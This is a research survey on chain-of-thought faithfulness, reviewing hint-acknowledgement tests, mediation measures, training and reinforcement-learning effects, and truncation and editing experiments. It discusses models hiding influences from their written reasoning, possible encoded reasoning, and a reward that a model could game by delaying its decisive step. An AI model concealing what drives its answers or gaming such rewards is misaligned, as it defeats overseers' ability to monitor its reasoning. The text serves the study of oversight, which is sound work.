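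Most well-known claims that chains of thought are unfaithful come from tests of verbalisation. Researchers add a hint to the question, select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and count how many of those chains acknowledge the hint. Zaman and Srivastava reproduced the usual result that chains often don't. Gemma switched to an answer attributed to a professor on 1,427 of 2,376 ARC-Easy questions, and a judge model found no acknowledgement of the hint in 1,181 of those chains. Llama-3-8B switched on 152 of 229 StrategyQA questions and acknowledged the hint in only two.

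They then replaced the chains that didn't acknowledge the hint with three dots to test whether the models' answers depended on those chains. For Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Easy with black squares, the answer changed in 58 of 95 cases, so the model often relied on chains that failed the verbalisation test. But in two other settings, the models didn't need the chain to follow the hint. Gemma kept its answer in all 83 StrategyQA cases with the professor hint, and Llama-3.3-70B changed only one of 471 answers on OpenbookQA with metadata.

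Whether a model mentions a hint also varies between attempts. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains that followed the hint would acknowledge it. With the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma at k = 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. Any constant, nonzero chance of a mention per chain would produce a rise with k. At 13% per chain, the probability of at least one mention in sixteen is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. Occasional, random faithfulness could therefore produce the rise, although Zaman and Srivastava argue that it would not and interpret the rise as evidence that single chains are incomplete. Their better evidence is that the chance barely changed with k for the other two hints, which suggests that models almost never mention some influences, however many chains are sampled.

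These counts depend heavily on the judge. On 100 chains that the researchers labelled by hand, their judge found only 31% of the real acknowledgements, and only 36% of the ones it reported were real. They repeated the three-dots test on chains with no hint-related words, and the overall pattern held. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested newer reasoning models, reports a similar dependence on the judge. The acknowledgement rate for hints that relied on flattery or agreement was 53.9% according to a Sonnet model and 97.3% according to the study's other classification method. By Sonnet's count, the rate was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and highest for hints that involved unethical information (79.4%).

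Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but reply that any notable degree of it is still dangerous. Much of the disagreement is over terms. Barez and colleagues call a chain causal if its steps measurably affect the answer, and faithful only if, among other requirements, it also discloses all the critical causes. By this definition, the chain about flowing mercury could be causal but would not be faithful. Zaman and Srivastava would call the same chain incomplete. The indirect effect is the relevant measure of whether the text matters, but it is little help in finding a hidden influence, because the text can carry that influence without mentioning it.

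Current reasoning models can rely very heavily on the reasoning they are given. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) chose requests for which three models included a particular element in over 99% of their responses, then inserted a hint against that element into the reasoning. The Qwen models kept the element in fewer than 15% of responses. DeepSeek-R1 kept it in 26% when the hint was extreme and 44% when it was plausible. Because the experimenters wrote the hint, this shows how far a model will follow text placed in its reasoning, but not how much its ordinary answers depend on reasoning it wrote itself.

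### Measuring the two routes without swapping texts

Newer methods try to separate the routes without pairing a question with foreign reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, block parts of the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text. Let P be the prompt, C the chain and A the answer. They compare the normal distribution over answers with the one that results when the answer can't draw directly on the prompt, and with the one that results when it can't draw on the chain:

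direct effect = KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

necessity of the chain = KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two distributions are. The mask for the direct effect cuts only the link from prompt to answer. The model still has access to the prompt when it processes the chain, so its internal states at the chain's positions may carry information from the prompt that the chain's words don't express. A small direct effect therefore doesn't prove that the written words alone were enough to produce the answer.

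To check their measures, Jia and colleagues took questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, on which a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its chains and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The necessity measure gave the opposite ranking, since removing the chain changed Qwen's answers less. Jia and colleagues conclude that the measure is biased, but it may be right. The hint remains in the prompt when the chain is removed, so a model can acknowledge the hint without needing the chain to follow it. How often a model acknowledges the hint is therefore a doubtful standard for judging a measure of reliance.

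Another fault of the direct-effect measure is that, in a model trained to repair code, it rose and fell with the model's certainty about its answer. This makes the measure hard to interpret when the model is nearly certain. Jia and colleagues prefer a measure based on gradients, which indicate how much a tiny change to each token would affect the answer. The prompt's share of this sensitivity and the chain's share both ranked the two models in the same order as the judges did. But gradients describe only very small changes, so they may not predict the effect of replacing a whole argument.

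Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, intervene on the internal states themselves. At one layer of the model, they overwrite the states at the chain's positions with states from a run without a chain, and record how much the log-probability of a reference answer falls. They repeat this at randomly chosen positions outside the chain, then compute

mediation index = (drop for chain − drop for control) / (drop for chain + drop for control)

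with negative values set to zero, and totals too small to measure reliably treated as zero. On StrategyQA, the average over layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.007 for the much larger Phi-4, 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and zero for Qwen3-4B. This looks like evidence that several models ignore their chains, but the researchers themselves caution against that reading. A model can take what it needs from the chain in an early layer and store it at other positions, after which overwriting the chain's states has no effect. The results also need checking. DialoGPT-large, an old model for casual conversation, scored about ten times as high as Qwen3-8B, and the entries for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every figure, which suggests a copying error.

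The two routes may not be separate inside the model. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removed selected internal features and found that the answer's probability fell by a similar amount whether the model wrote a chain of thought or answered directly. Mediation analysis can show that changing a text changes the answer, but the model may use the same stored knowledge whether or not it writes down its reasoning.

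## Changing how the task model is trained

How much a task model relies on explanations depends partly on the explanations it saw in training. If those explanations always pointed to the right answer, following them was the easiest way to do well, and the model may keep following them when they are wrong. Several research groups have varied the training explanations and measured how the model's answers change.

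### Learning to trust explanations, then to discount them

In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) trained BERT classifiers on e-SNLI and ECQA. ECQA adds detailed human explanations to the five-choice questions in CommonsenseQA. For ECQA, the classifier saw the question, one candidate answer and an explanation of why that candidate was right or wrong. It labelled each candidate "justify" or "refute", and the candidate with the highest "justify" score counted as its answer.

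Two versions of GPT-2 wrote the machine explanations. The single-task version learned only to write explanations, while the multi-task version also learned to classify the candidates. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

| Explanations in training | Explanations at test | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.8 | 89.8 |
| Human | Human | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Human | Single-task GPT-2 | 25.3 | 84.4 |
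| Human, then single-task GPT-2 | Single-task GPT-2 | 46.0 | 86.6 |
| Human | Multi-task GPT-2 | 23.1 | 84.3 |
| Human, then multi-task GPT-2 | Multi-task GPT-2 | 46.8 | 86.3 |

The accuracy of the ECQA classifier trained on human explanations fell from 94.5% to 25.3% when it received GPT-2's explanations, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Only the explanations differed, so at least 69% of its answers changed. Some human explanations in ECQA state that a candidate is not a correct option, and the classifier may have learned to rely on such wording. GPT-2 explained each candidate without being given the correct answer, so its explanations could be wrong but worded just as confidently.

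Further training on GPT-2's explanations raised accuracy to 46.0%, above the 33.8% of the classifier without explanations. But that baseline is weak, since Rajani and colleagues' BERT had answered 56.7% of a five-choice version correctly without explanations. Kunz and colleagues also report macro F1, calculated on the "justify" and "refute" labels instead of the final choice. The classifier without explanations had the lowest macro F1, at 0.378, and even the classifier whose accuracy fell to 25.3% scored 0.514.

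The clearest evidence that training determines how much a model relies on explanations comes from two more ECQA classifiers. Kunz and colleagues trained these only on GPT-2's unreliable explanations, then tested them with human ones. They scored 52.2% (single-task) and 47.9% (multi-task), while the classifier trained on human explanations scored 94.5% with the same test explanations.

Kunz and colleagues conclude that such a classifier can partly distinguish reliable from unreliable information. The single-task result supports this, since accuracy was 11.6 points higher with human explanations than with GPT-2's. The multi-task classifier gained only one point from the human explanations, so it had apparently learned little about which explanations were reliable.

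### When lower reliance is correct

A simple calculation shows why a good task model should sometimes disregard an explanation. Suppose that the snack question alone supports "raisins" with probability p, and that explanations from a certain source favour the right answer with probability q. If the two sources of evidence err independently and the explanation favours "peanuts", then

odds of "raisins" = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − q) / q]

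If there are two options and the question and explanation favor different ones, the model should therefore follow the explanation only if q is greater than p. Suppose p is 0.8. If the explanations are right 95% of the time, the probability of "raisins" falls to about 17%, and the model should switch to "peanuts". If they are right only 60% of the time, the probability is still about 73%, and the model should keep its answer. A flip test would record high reliance in the first case and none in the second, although the model used the evidence correctly in both.

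Training on human explanations in effect teaches the classifier that q is high, and further training on GPT-2's explanations lowers its estimate of q. The classifier then relies less on explanations, which is an improvement if the explanations are poor. On e-SNLI, reliance did not drop enough. The classifiers could have matched the 89.8% baseline by ignoring GPT-2's explanations, but even after further training they scored about three points below it.

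A low reliance score is hard to judge without knowing how good the explanations were, because a model may be right to discount unsound ones. A better test would give one model both sound and unsound explanations and check whether it follows the sound ones more often. Even when a model is right to discount an explanation, an overseer learns little from that explanation about the model's answer.

### The quantity and quality of training explanations

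Rajani and colleagues' BERT was also trained on human explanations and then given machine-written ones, but its performance didn't collapse. Kunz and colleagues suggest that the CoS-E explanations used in training were poor enough that the model learned not to rely on them too heavily.

Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) provide some support for this idea in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*. They fine-tuned T5-Base on CommonsenseQA and attached human explanations from CoS-E or ECQA to between 5% and 100% of the training questions. One researcher sorted the 1,221 CoS-E test explanations by whether they leaked the answer and whether they added background knowledge. The last column of the table covers the 533 that did neither, such as "This word is most relevant".

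| Explanations in training | Accuracy with no explanation (%) | Accuracy with an uninformative explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| CoS-E, 30% of questions | 53.1 | 56.7 |
| CoS-E, all questions | 48.2 | 58.0 |
| ECQA, 30% of questions | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| ECQA, all questions | 38.1 | 39.4 |

A model trained with an ECQA explanation for every question lost 19 points when it had to answer without one. It had learned to rely on the explanations, although some of the drop may have occurred because the input format was new to it. Leaving most training questions without explanations largely prevented the problem.

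When given uninformative explanations, the model trained fully on CoS-E scored 18.6 points higher than the one trained fully on ECQA. Many CoS-E explanations are uninformative, so the first model may have learned to rely on the question instead. But the test explanations also came from CoS-E, so part of the difference may be due to that model's familiarity with their style.

A model can also learn to rely on a feature of the explanation unrelated to the reasons it gives, such as sentence order. ECQA explanations discuss the correct option first. When Sun and colleagues trained T5 on all of them in their original order, it scored 97.8% on explanations in that order but only 76.3% when they shuffled the sentences. They therefore shuffled the sentences in the training explanations for the ECQA results in the table.

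Just over half of the CoS-E explanations leaked the answer, and only 59 added background knowledge without leaking it. On these 59 questions, attaching CoS-E explanations to 5% of the training data raised accuracy from 40.7% to 59.9%. Sun and colleagues describe this as a 47% improvement, but the 40.7% baseline comes from a model that was trained without explanations and then given them at test time. Giving such a model explanations at test time lowered its accuracy on the whole test set from 57.0% to 46.1%.

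Some of the 19-point gain must therefore come from learning to handle the extra text. The same training raised accuracy by 8.7 points on questions with uninformative explanations, which gives an estimate of that part. That leaves about ten points, or only six questions, for the background knowledge.

QuaRTz, a set of two-option questions about how quantities relate, is a larger test in which the explanations don't give away the answer. Each question comes with a general statement, for example that a given volume of a denser substance is heavier. T5 scored 70.9% on the questions alone and 81.5% when it had these statements throughout training and testing. When only 5% to 30% of the training questions had statements, it scored between 67.9% and 71.5%, no better than the baseline. T5 evidently needed many more examples to learn to use explanations of this kind.

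Sun and colleagues also trained task models on explanations written by T5. These models scored about 44% to 46% when tested with the same kind of explanations, well below the 57.0% baseline. Yet the model trained with T5's ECQA-style explanations for every question scored 93.4% when tested with human-written ones, so it had hardly learned to discount explanations.

This seems to contradict Kunz and colleagues' results. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues' explainer had trained on the same questions it then explained for the task model's training. Its explanations of those questions were probably more accurate than its explanations of new ones, so the task model would have learned to rely on them too much. Researchers could test this by training the task model on explanations of questions the explainer had not trained on.

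### Training on altered reasoning

FRODO, a method that Paul and colleagues developed after their mediation analysis, deliberately trains a small task model to follow its reasoning. A separate explainer learns to prefer correct reasoning over reasoning that is irrelevant or leads to a different answer. The task model then sees each question x with correct reasoning r and the correct answer y, and again with altered reasoning r′ and the matching wrong answer y′. Its training combines three losses, quantities that training tries to make small:

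- correct answer: −log P(y | x, r)
- altered answer: −log P(y′ | x, r′)
- ranking: max(0, 1 − [h(x, r, y) − h(x, r′, y)])

In the snack question, the second loss trains the model to answer "peanuts" when the explanation describes peanuts as sweet. The question is identical in both versions, so a model that used only the question could not do well on both. In the ranking loss, h is the model's raw score for an answer. This loss reaches zero once "raisins" scores at least one unit higher with the true explanation than with the reversed one. The paper has a plus sign where the formula above has a minus, presumably a misprint, since a plus would reward the opposite behaviour.

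FRODO raised T5-3B's accuracy on all four tasks compared with ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning. The gains ranged from 3.9 points on QASC, a set of science questions, to 17 points on StrategyQA, where accuracy rose from 65.1% to 82.1%. In the smaller T5-large, removing the altered-answer loss lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average.

To test reliance, Paul and colleagues replaced the reasoning with altered reasoning from GPT-4. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell by 39.9 points with FRODO and by 32.2 with ordinary fine-tuning. On QuaRel, a set of questions about how quantities relate, it fell by 31.2 and 29.2 points, respectively. They interpret the larger falls with FRODO as a sign that its answers follow the reasoning more closely.

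However, FRODO also had more accuracy to lose. As a share of each model's accuracy in the main results, the falls are almost equal, at about half on StrategyQA and a third on QuaRel. This comparison is rough because the main results used the models' own reasoning instead of GPT-4's. FRODO's falls shrank to 34.6 and 28.7 points without the altered-answer loss, so training with it may have increased reliance, but the change in accuracy could again explain part of the difference.

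FRODO's training rewards the task model for following reasoning to a wrong answer, which is the opposite of what helped Kunz and colleagues' classifiers. In terms of the earlier calculation, it trains the model to act as if q were close to 1. This is risky with a poor explainer. In a manual check, 77% of the explainer's reasoning was relevant on QuaRel, but only 59% on OpenbookQA. Accuracy still rose on both tasks, so either the irrelevant reasoning did little harm or the model had not learned to follow all the reasoning it was given.

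### When explanations in training do harm

Training a model to write explanations before its answers can make the answers worse. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets, once to give only the answer and once to explain first. GPT-3.5 wrote the training explanations, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. Explaining first raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of the four mathematics datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the drop was 9.2 points, or 4.7 after a search for better training settings.

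To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues replaced the explanations for three datasets with meaningless "think" markers. They matched the number of markers to the average length of the explanations, from 32 on Winogrande to 55 on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy returned to about the level of the answer-only model, so the harm came from the content of the explanations. The format and the extra computation made little difference.

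This result is consistent with the model relying on its own bad explanations. In one Winogrande question, Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter to watch television because ___ wakes up late. The model wrote that Jeffrey stays up because the other person wakes up late, and chose Hunter. Zhu and colleagues examined 100 questions that the answer-only model got right and the explaining model got wrong. The explanation was illogical or missed the point in 75 of them and restated the problem in 23. The answer contradicted the explanation in only two.

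The blank markers can't show, however, whether the harm arose during training or at test time. Learning to write explanations may have made the model worse at the task, whatever it wrote at test time. Giving the trained model correct explanations for the questions it got wrong would help settle this. If it then answered correctly, its own bad explanations would be the more likely cause.

Training a model on explanations can change its answers even when it gives the answer before the explanation. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained six models to answer and then explain. They tested whether the models relied on misleading shortcuts, such as the word "sleeping", which often appears in e-SNLI training examples labeled "contradiction". Learning to explain tended to reduce this reliance when there was little training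 data and increase it when there was more, but the effect varied widely between models. A change in accuracy after training on explanations therefore doesn't by itself show that the model uses them at test time.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers of current reasoning models often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and an automatic check of the answer determines the reward. The reward does not require the answer to depend on the chain of thought.

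Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B in this way on 40 kinds of automatically checked problems. They measured reliance by cutting the chain short at every token. If p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k of T tokens, then

causal importance = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T)

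where JS (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far the probability at each cut is from the final one. The score is near zero if the answer is as likely at the start of the chain as at the end.

Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Gains in accuracy did not correlate significantly with changes in causal importance (0.17). On a task that required several changes to a matrix, accuracy improved while the chain shrank to a general plan without the intermediate matrices.

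A low score can also occur when a model works out the answer early in the chain and spends the rest checking it. Yu and colleagues therefore trained separate models to answer immediately and compared them with models that reasoned first. On tasks where causal importance was low and a second model could rarely get the same answer from the chain alone as from the chain and question together, the models that answered immediately were on average about five points more accurate. On the remaining tasks, the models that reasoned first were 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that the model could learn the first group of tasks without a chain, although a model trained to write one might still use it.

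*RFEval*, the benchmark that inserts faulty reasoning into a model's chain, also found a decline. MiMo-7B met its standard of faithfulness in 60.1% of cases without reinforcement learning and 46.3% with it. For Olmo-3-7B, the rates were 61.4% and 50.9%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a loss of 10 to 14 points from this kind of training, but that appears to be the same result rather than independent confirmation.

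The decline in *RFEval* doesn't necessarily mean that the models relied less on their chains, because most failures across the benchmark were unexplained changes of position. Reinforcement learning may have made the models better at recovering from planted errors without making them mention the errors. The same doubt applies to Jia and Mu's finding, mentioned in *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), that models followed a corrupted step less after training for reasoning.

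*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness also generally declined in models that process both images and text. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) examined a chess model whose intermediate "thoughts" are internal states instead of words. Reinforcement learning changed how much the model depended on having these thoughts to keep working, but the paper found no evidence that the model used their content before or after the training.

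### Training for reliance

Fine-tuning a model on a few good examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning can make it rely more on its chain of thought. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which causal importance had been close to zero and fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with the final answers left out. After reinforcement learning, causal importance was about 0.05 with no examples, 0.18 to 0.28 with two or eight, and 0.4 with 64 or 512. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to 50–63% with the larger sets. The model may have bypassed its chain of thought at first because it could not yet write a useful one.

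They also added the causal importance score directly to the reward, which raised the score without lowering accuracy. But a model could earn this reward by delaying the decisive step until the end of the chain, because the answer would then stay improbable at most of the points where the chain is cut. The chains also became more informative to the second model, which is somewhat reassuring because that model had no part in the reward. Reversing a step would be a useful further check, because the reward did not train the model to respond to that edit.

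*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* describes training image-and-text models with credit only for answers that were both correct and consistent with the chain of thought. This helped preserve consistency, but the paper also describes training in which models learned shortcuts rather than how to tell valid reasoning from invalid. Jia and colleagues instead tried to make information from the prompt reach the answer through the chain, and consider this approach promising.

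## Cutting and editing a model's own chain of thought

Yu and colleagues calculate their causal importance score by cutting a chain of thought short and checking whether the model already gives its final answer. Three years earlier, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a similar test and also altered chains in three other ways. The models it studied are now several generations old, but its tests are still a useful starting point because each one checks for a different way a chain could misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

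### Four tests from 2023

The main model was an assistant with 175 billion parameters, trained with human feedback. For each multiple-choice question, it wrote 100 chains of thought, most of them three to six sentences long, and then chose an option.

In the early answering test, the researchers had the model answer with none of its chain of thought, with only the first sentence, with the first two, and so on. If the answer is the same however little of the chain is left, the reasoning is probably post hoc, meaning the model wrote it when the conclusion was already settled.

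The second test checks for post hoc reasoning by adding a mistake to the chain. Another model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The rewrite changed 24% to 20%, which led the original model to 6%. Since 6% was not among the options, the model chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, although the correct answer, 7.2%, is slightly closer to 6%.

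Paraphrasing a chain of thought tests whether its wording encodes information that a human reader would miss. A model that had not seen the question reworded the opening sentences, and the original model then wrote the rest. The researchers didn't reword whole chains because the last sentences almost always state the answer, which would survive any paraphrase.

The filler test replaces the chain with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain for that question. If the dots raise accuracy, the model may be using the extra computation for reasoning it never writes down.

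### Results by task and model size

The table gives accuracy in percent and scores for the two tests of post hoc reasoning. An early answering score of 0.44 means roughly that the answer from a shortened chain differed from the final answer 44% of the time, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the chain. The mistake score is the same kind of average, taken over the places where they inserted a mistake.

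| Task | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Early answering | Added mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
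| ARC-Challenge (science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Adding the whole chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on each of the three science sets at the bottom of the table. The accuracies nearly guarantee this for ARC-Easy, because a model that is right 96% of the time both with and without a chain must give the same answer at least 92% of the time. Except on TruthfulQA, the early answering scores fall as accuracy without a chain rises, so they partly measure how easy the questions were for the model.

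Lanham and colleagues report little correlation between the early answering score and the accuracy gained from the chain. Across the eight tasks in the table, the correlation is about 0.72, but without AQuA it is about −0.1. On LogiQA, for example, the chain often changed the answer, but accuracy rose by only one point because gains and losses again nearly cancelled.

Added mistakes scored higher than early answering on every task. One possible reason is that a false statement can mislead a model that did not need the true one. But the model also generated the rest of the chain again after each mistake, which can change the answer by chance. Having the model continue from the original, correct sentence would show how often that happens.

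Filler did not raise accuracy on any task, and slightly lowered it on TruthfulQA and OpenbookQA. Some newer models benefit from filler, as the comparison of content and computation showed, so the 2023 result doesn't hold for models in general. Accuracy with paraphrased openings was close to the original on almost every task, which is evidence against the model encoding information in its exact wording. Information encoded in the choice of which facts to mention could survive paraphrasing.

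To compare models of different sizes, the researchers measured only how often the answer changed when they removed the whole chain. On seven of the eight tasks, the answer changed more often for a model with 13 billion parameters than for one with 175 billion. On six tasks, it changed more often for the 13-billion model than for a model of any other size, including smaller models, which gained little or no accuracy from a chain. On addition problems, the larger models' answers depended less on the chain.

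Lanham and colleagues conclude that overseers who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. Their test doesn't support a conclusion this strong because, as they write, post hoc reasoning is not necessarily unfaithful.

### When the answer settles

Current reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before answering, so researchers can track the answer through a much longer chain. Two 2026 studies did this and seem to disagree.

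Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped the chain of thought after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They report that the answer of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed on only 32% of questions. After the answer last changed, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used a similar procedure on additions of four- and six-digit numbers. He took chains from three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and had the model at each stage answer from parts of every chain. Halfway through the chain, at most 18.8% of answers were correct and stayed correct, whichever stage had produced the chain and whichever gave the answer. At 80% of the way through, the highest figure was only 44.4%, and at the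 end the figures ranged from 40.0% to 84.4%.

Much of this disagreement comes from what each study counts as settled. Suppose a model adds 264 and 964, and an experimenter asks for the answer after each sentence of its chain. These answers are invented:

| Sentences available | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer on request | 1228 | 1228 | 1164 | 1164 | 1228 | 64 | 1228 | 1228 |

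The model gives the correct answer, 1228, before it has written anything. But if the answer counts as settled only once it stops changing, it settles after the sixth of seven sentences. Under a third rule, a new answer counts only if it lasts at least three sentences, and by that rule the model never changes its answer.

Dalton's measure of commitment uses the strict rule, so a single later error postpones the commitment point. Datta and colleagues also record the last change, but they report a smoothed version too, which counts a new answer only if it persists for several sentences. Their 32% seems to come from the smoothed answers, pooled over all questions. Without smoothing, the pooled share for Qwen3-4B is about 37%.

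Their definition also doesn't require the settled answer to be correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the answer never changed in 39.2% of cases, but accuracy was only 5.2%, so most of those unchanging answers must have been wrong. Under Dalton's definition, a model that keeps the same wrong answer throughout never counts as committing.

The tasks matter at least as much as the definitions. The table gives the percentages for Qwen3-4B. Judging from the published figures, the last column seems to cover only questions on which the answer changed at least once.

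| Task | Answer never changed | Never changed, smoothed | Reasoning tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6 | 67.0 | 35.7 |
| Short numerical answer | 19.4 | 23.5 | 42.6 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7 | 98.8 | 41.3 |

Tool-choice questions hardly needed reasoning, so they lower the overall share of changed answers. On numerical questions, which are the most similar to Dalton's additions, the answer changed at least once in about 80% of cases. Answering these questions before any reasoning would have lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 60 points, compared with 15 on multiple choice. "Decide early" therefore poorly describes what the model did on calculations.

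Even on numerical questions, the answer last changed, on average, a little past the middle of the chain, earlier than most of Dalton's commitments. One reason may be that Datta and colleagues used only answers that fit in a single token. With a six-digit sum, an interrupted model has more chances to get a digit wrong.

The early finding extends to some harder questions. The answer never changed in 35.5% of cases on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and in 27.2% of cases on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. The AIME result may rest on very few problems, because 27.2% and the reported accuracy of 72.7% are close to 3 and 8 problems out of 11.

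Dalton also found that many models could add the numbers correctly before seeing any of the chain, did much worse after its first few steps, and recovered near the end. An interrupted chain often ends on a partial result, such as the sum of one column, and the model may give that number when made to answer, so the drop doesn't mean that the model had lost the information. Dalton therefore distinguishes being able to produce an answer from having settled on it. The same caution applies when researchers read an early answer from a model's internal states.

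Neither study shows that the text after the last change served no purpose. The model may have been checking its work, and a failed check could have changed the answer. An answer that stays the same when the chain of thought is cut short might still change if a false step replaced the missing text, as with the invented model A at the start.

### Which parts of the text matter

A model that needs a finished chain to answer may need only a small part of it. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) removed, hid and shuffled parts of completed chains. Their most detailed tests used GPT-OSS-120B on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 competition, with ten chains per problem. Each altered chain ended with "Thus, the answer is", and the model had to complete the sentence immediately.

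| Change to the finished chain | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3 |
| Lines in random order | 90.9 |
| All letters removed | 90.0 |
| All letters replaced with a blank symbol | 96.0 |
| Correct answer replaced with a blank symbol | 73.3 |
| All letters and the correct answer removed | 58.7 |
| All digits replaced with a blank symbol | 0.0 |

Removing every letter lowered the score by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. The researchers conclude that the prose in mathematical chains is redundant and that the numbers contain the information.

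This conclusion is about reading an answer off finished reasoning, and it doesn't show that the model could have solved the problem without prose. In one published example, the model has to add up the number bases in which one number divides another. Its chain reaches the correct total, 70, and states it seven times, mostly in sentences such as "Thus answer 70". Removing the letters still leaves "21+49 = 70", so a reader who knew no mathematics could probably guess which number to copy.

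The prose matters more when the model can't copy the answer. With the question removed and the correct answer hidden, accuracy was 63.7%. Hiding the letters as well reduced it to 18.8%. The words apparently helped the model work out what the remaining numbers meant, but this effect didn't show when the model had the answer or the question, because either could substitute for the words.

The order of the lines also matters more outside mathematics. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the lines on CodeElo, a set of programming problems, accuracy fell by 9.6 points for OLMo-3.1-32B and 6.9 for GPT-OSS-120B. This contradicts their statement that shuffling the lines lowers accuracy by less than half a point across all models and subjects. Shuffling all the words in the chain reduced OLMo's score on CodeElo from 55.9% to 0.3%.

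The researchers then inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the correct answer. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy was 91.3% both without these sentences and with the largest number of them, so the model wasn't just choosing the most frequent candidate. When the lines were in random order, however, the false answers lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 86.3%. The false number was easy to discount because it was the same in every chain and had no calculation behind it. Changing a step and carrying the error through to the conclusion would be a stronger test of whether the model follows the reasoning.

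Making the model answer immediately is a sensible precaution here, because a model that can keep writing may solve the problem again. When given no chain, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 46.3% on the AIME problems if it could write freely and zero if it had to answer immediately. The same precaution would have changed what Lanham and colleagues' mistake test measured, because in that test the model continued its chain and could correct the error.

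Dalton left the words of a chain unchanged but blocked the model's attention to selected parts while it wrote the rest. When he blocked the step that applied a carry in an addition, the relevant digit was about as likely to change as when he blocked a random step. When he also blocked the preceding step, which had established the carry, the fully trained model's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%. Blocking a random pair of steps reduced it to 78.6%.

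Testing one sentence at a time can make a chain look less important than it is, because the model can recover the missing information from a neighbouring sentence. However, the sample is small. The paper describes a set of 51 problems, but all the published accuracies are multiples of 1/28, so they probably come from only 28. Blocking the pair also affected more than the carry, since it changed other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing.

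### Inserting a thought

Chen and colleagues' false answers had little effect when they appeared in a finished chain that supported a different answer. Text at the start of the reasoning can have a much larger effect. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and found that an inserted sentence usually made the models leave out an item they would otherwise almost always have included. In the extreme version of the sentence, the reason to avoid Einstein was that he was human and the model hated humans. In the plausible version, the reason was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name.

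DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B produced 15,000 lists without an inserted sentence and 30,000 with one. The models could easily have answered these requests without reasoning, yet the insertions had large effects, which rules out the idea that the reasoning text has no influence on the answer.

The results are weaker evidence that the models follow arguments, because each inserted sentence contained both a reason and a decision to leave out the item. The extreme version also repeated the decision in capital letters. The model may have followed the decision and ignored the reason. Comparing the full sentence with "I should avoid Einstein" alone would test whether the reason had any effect. The answers were also matters of opinion, so the model could leave out Einstein without contradicting anything it knew.

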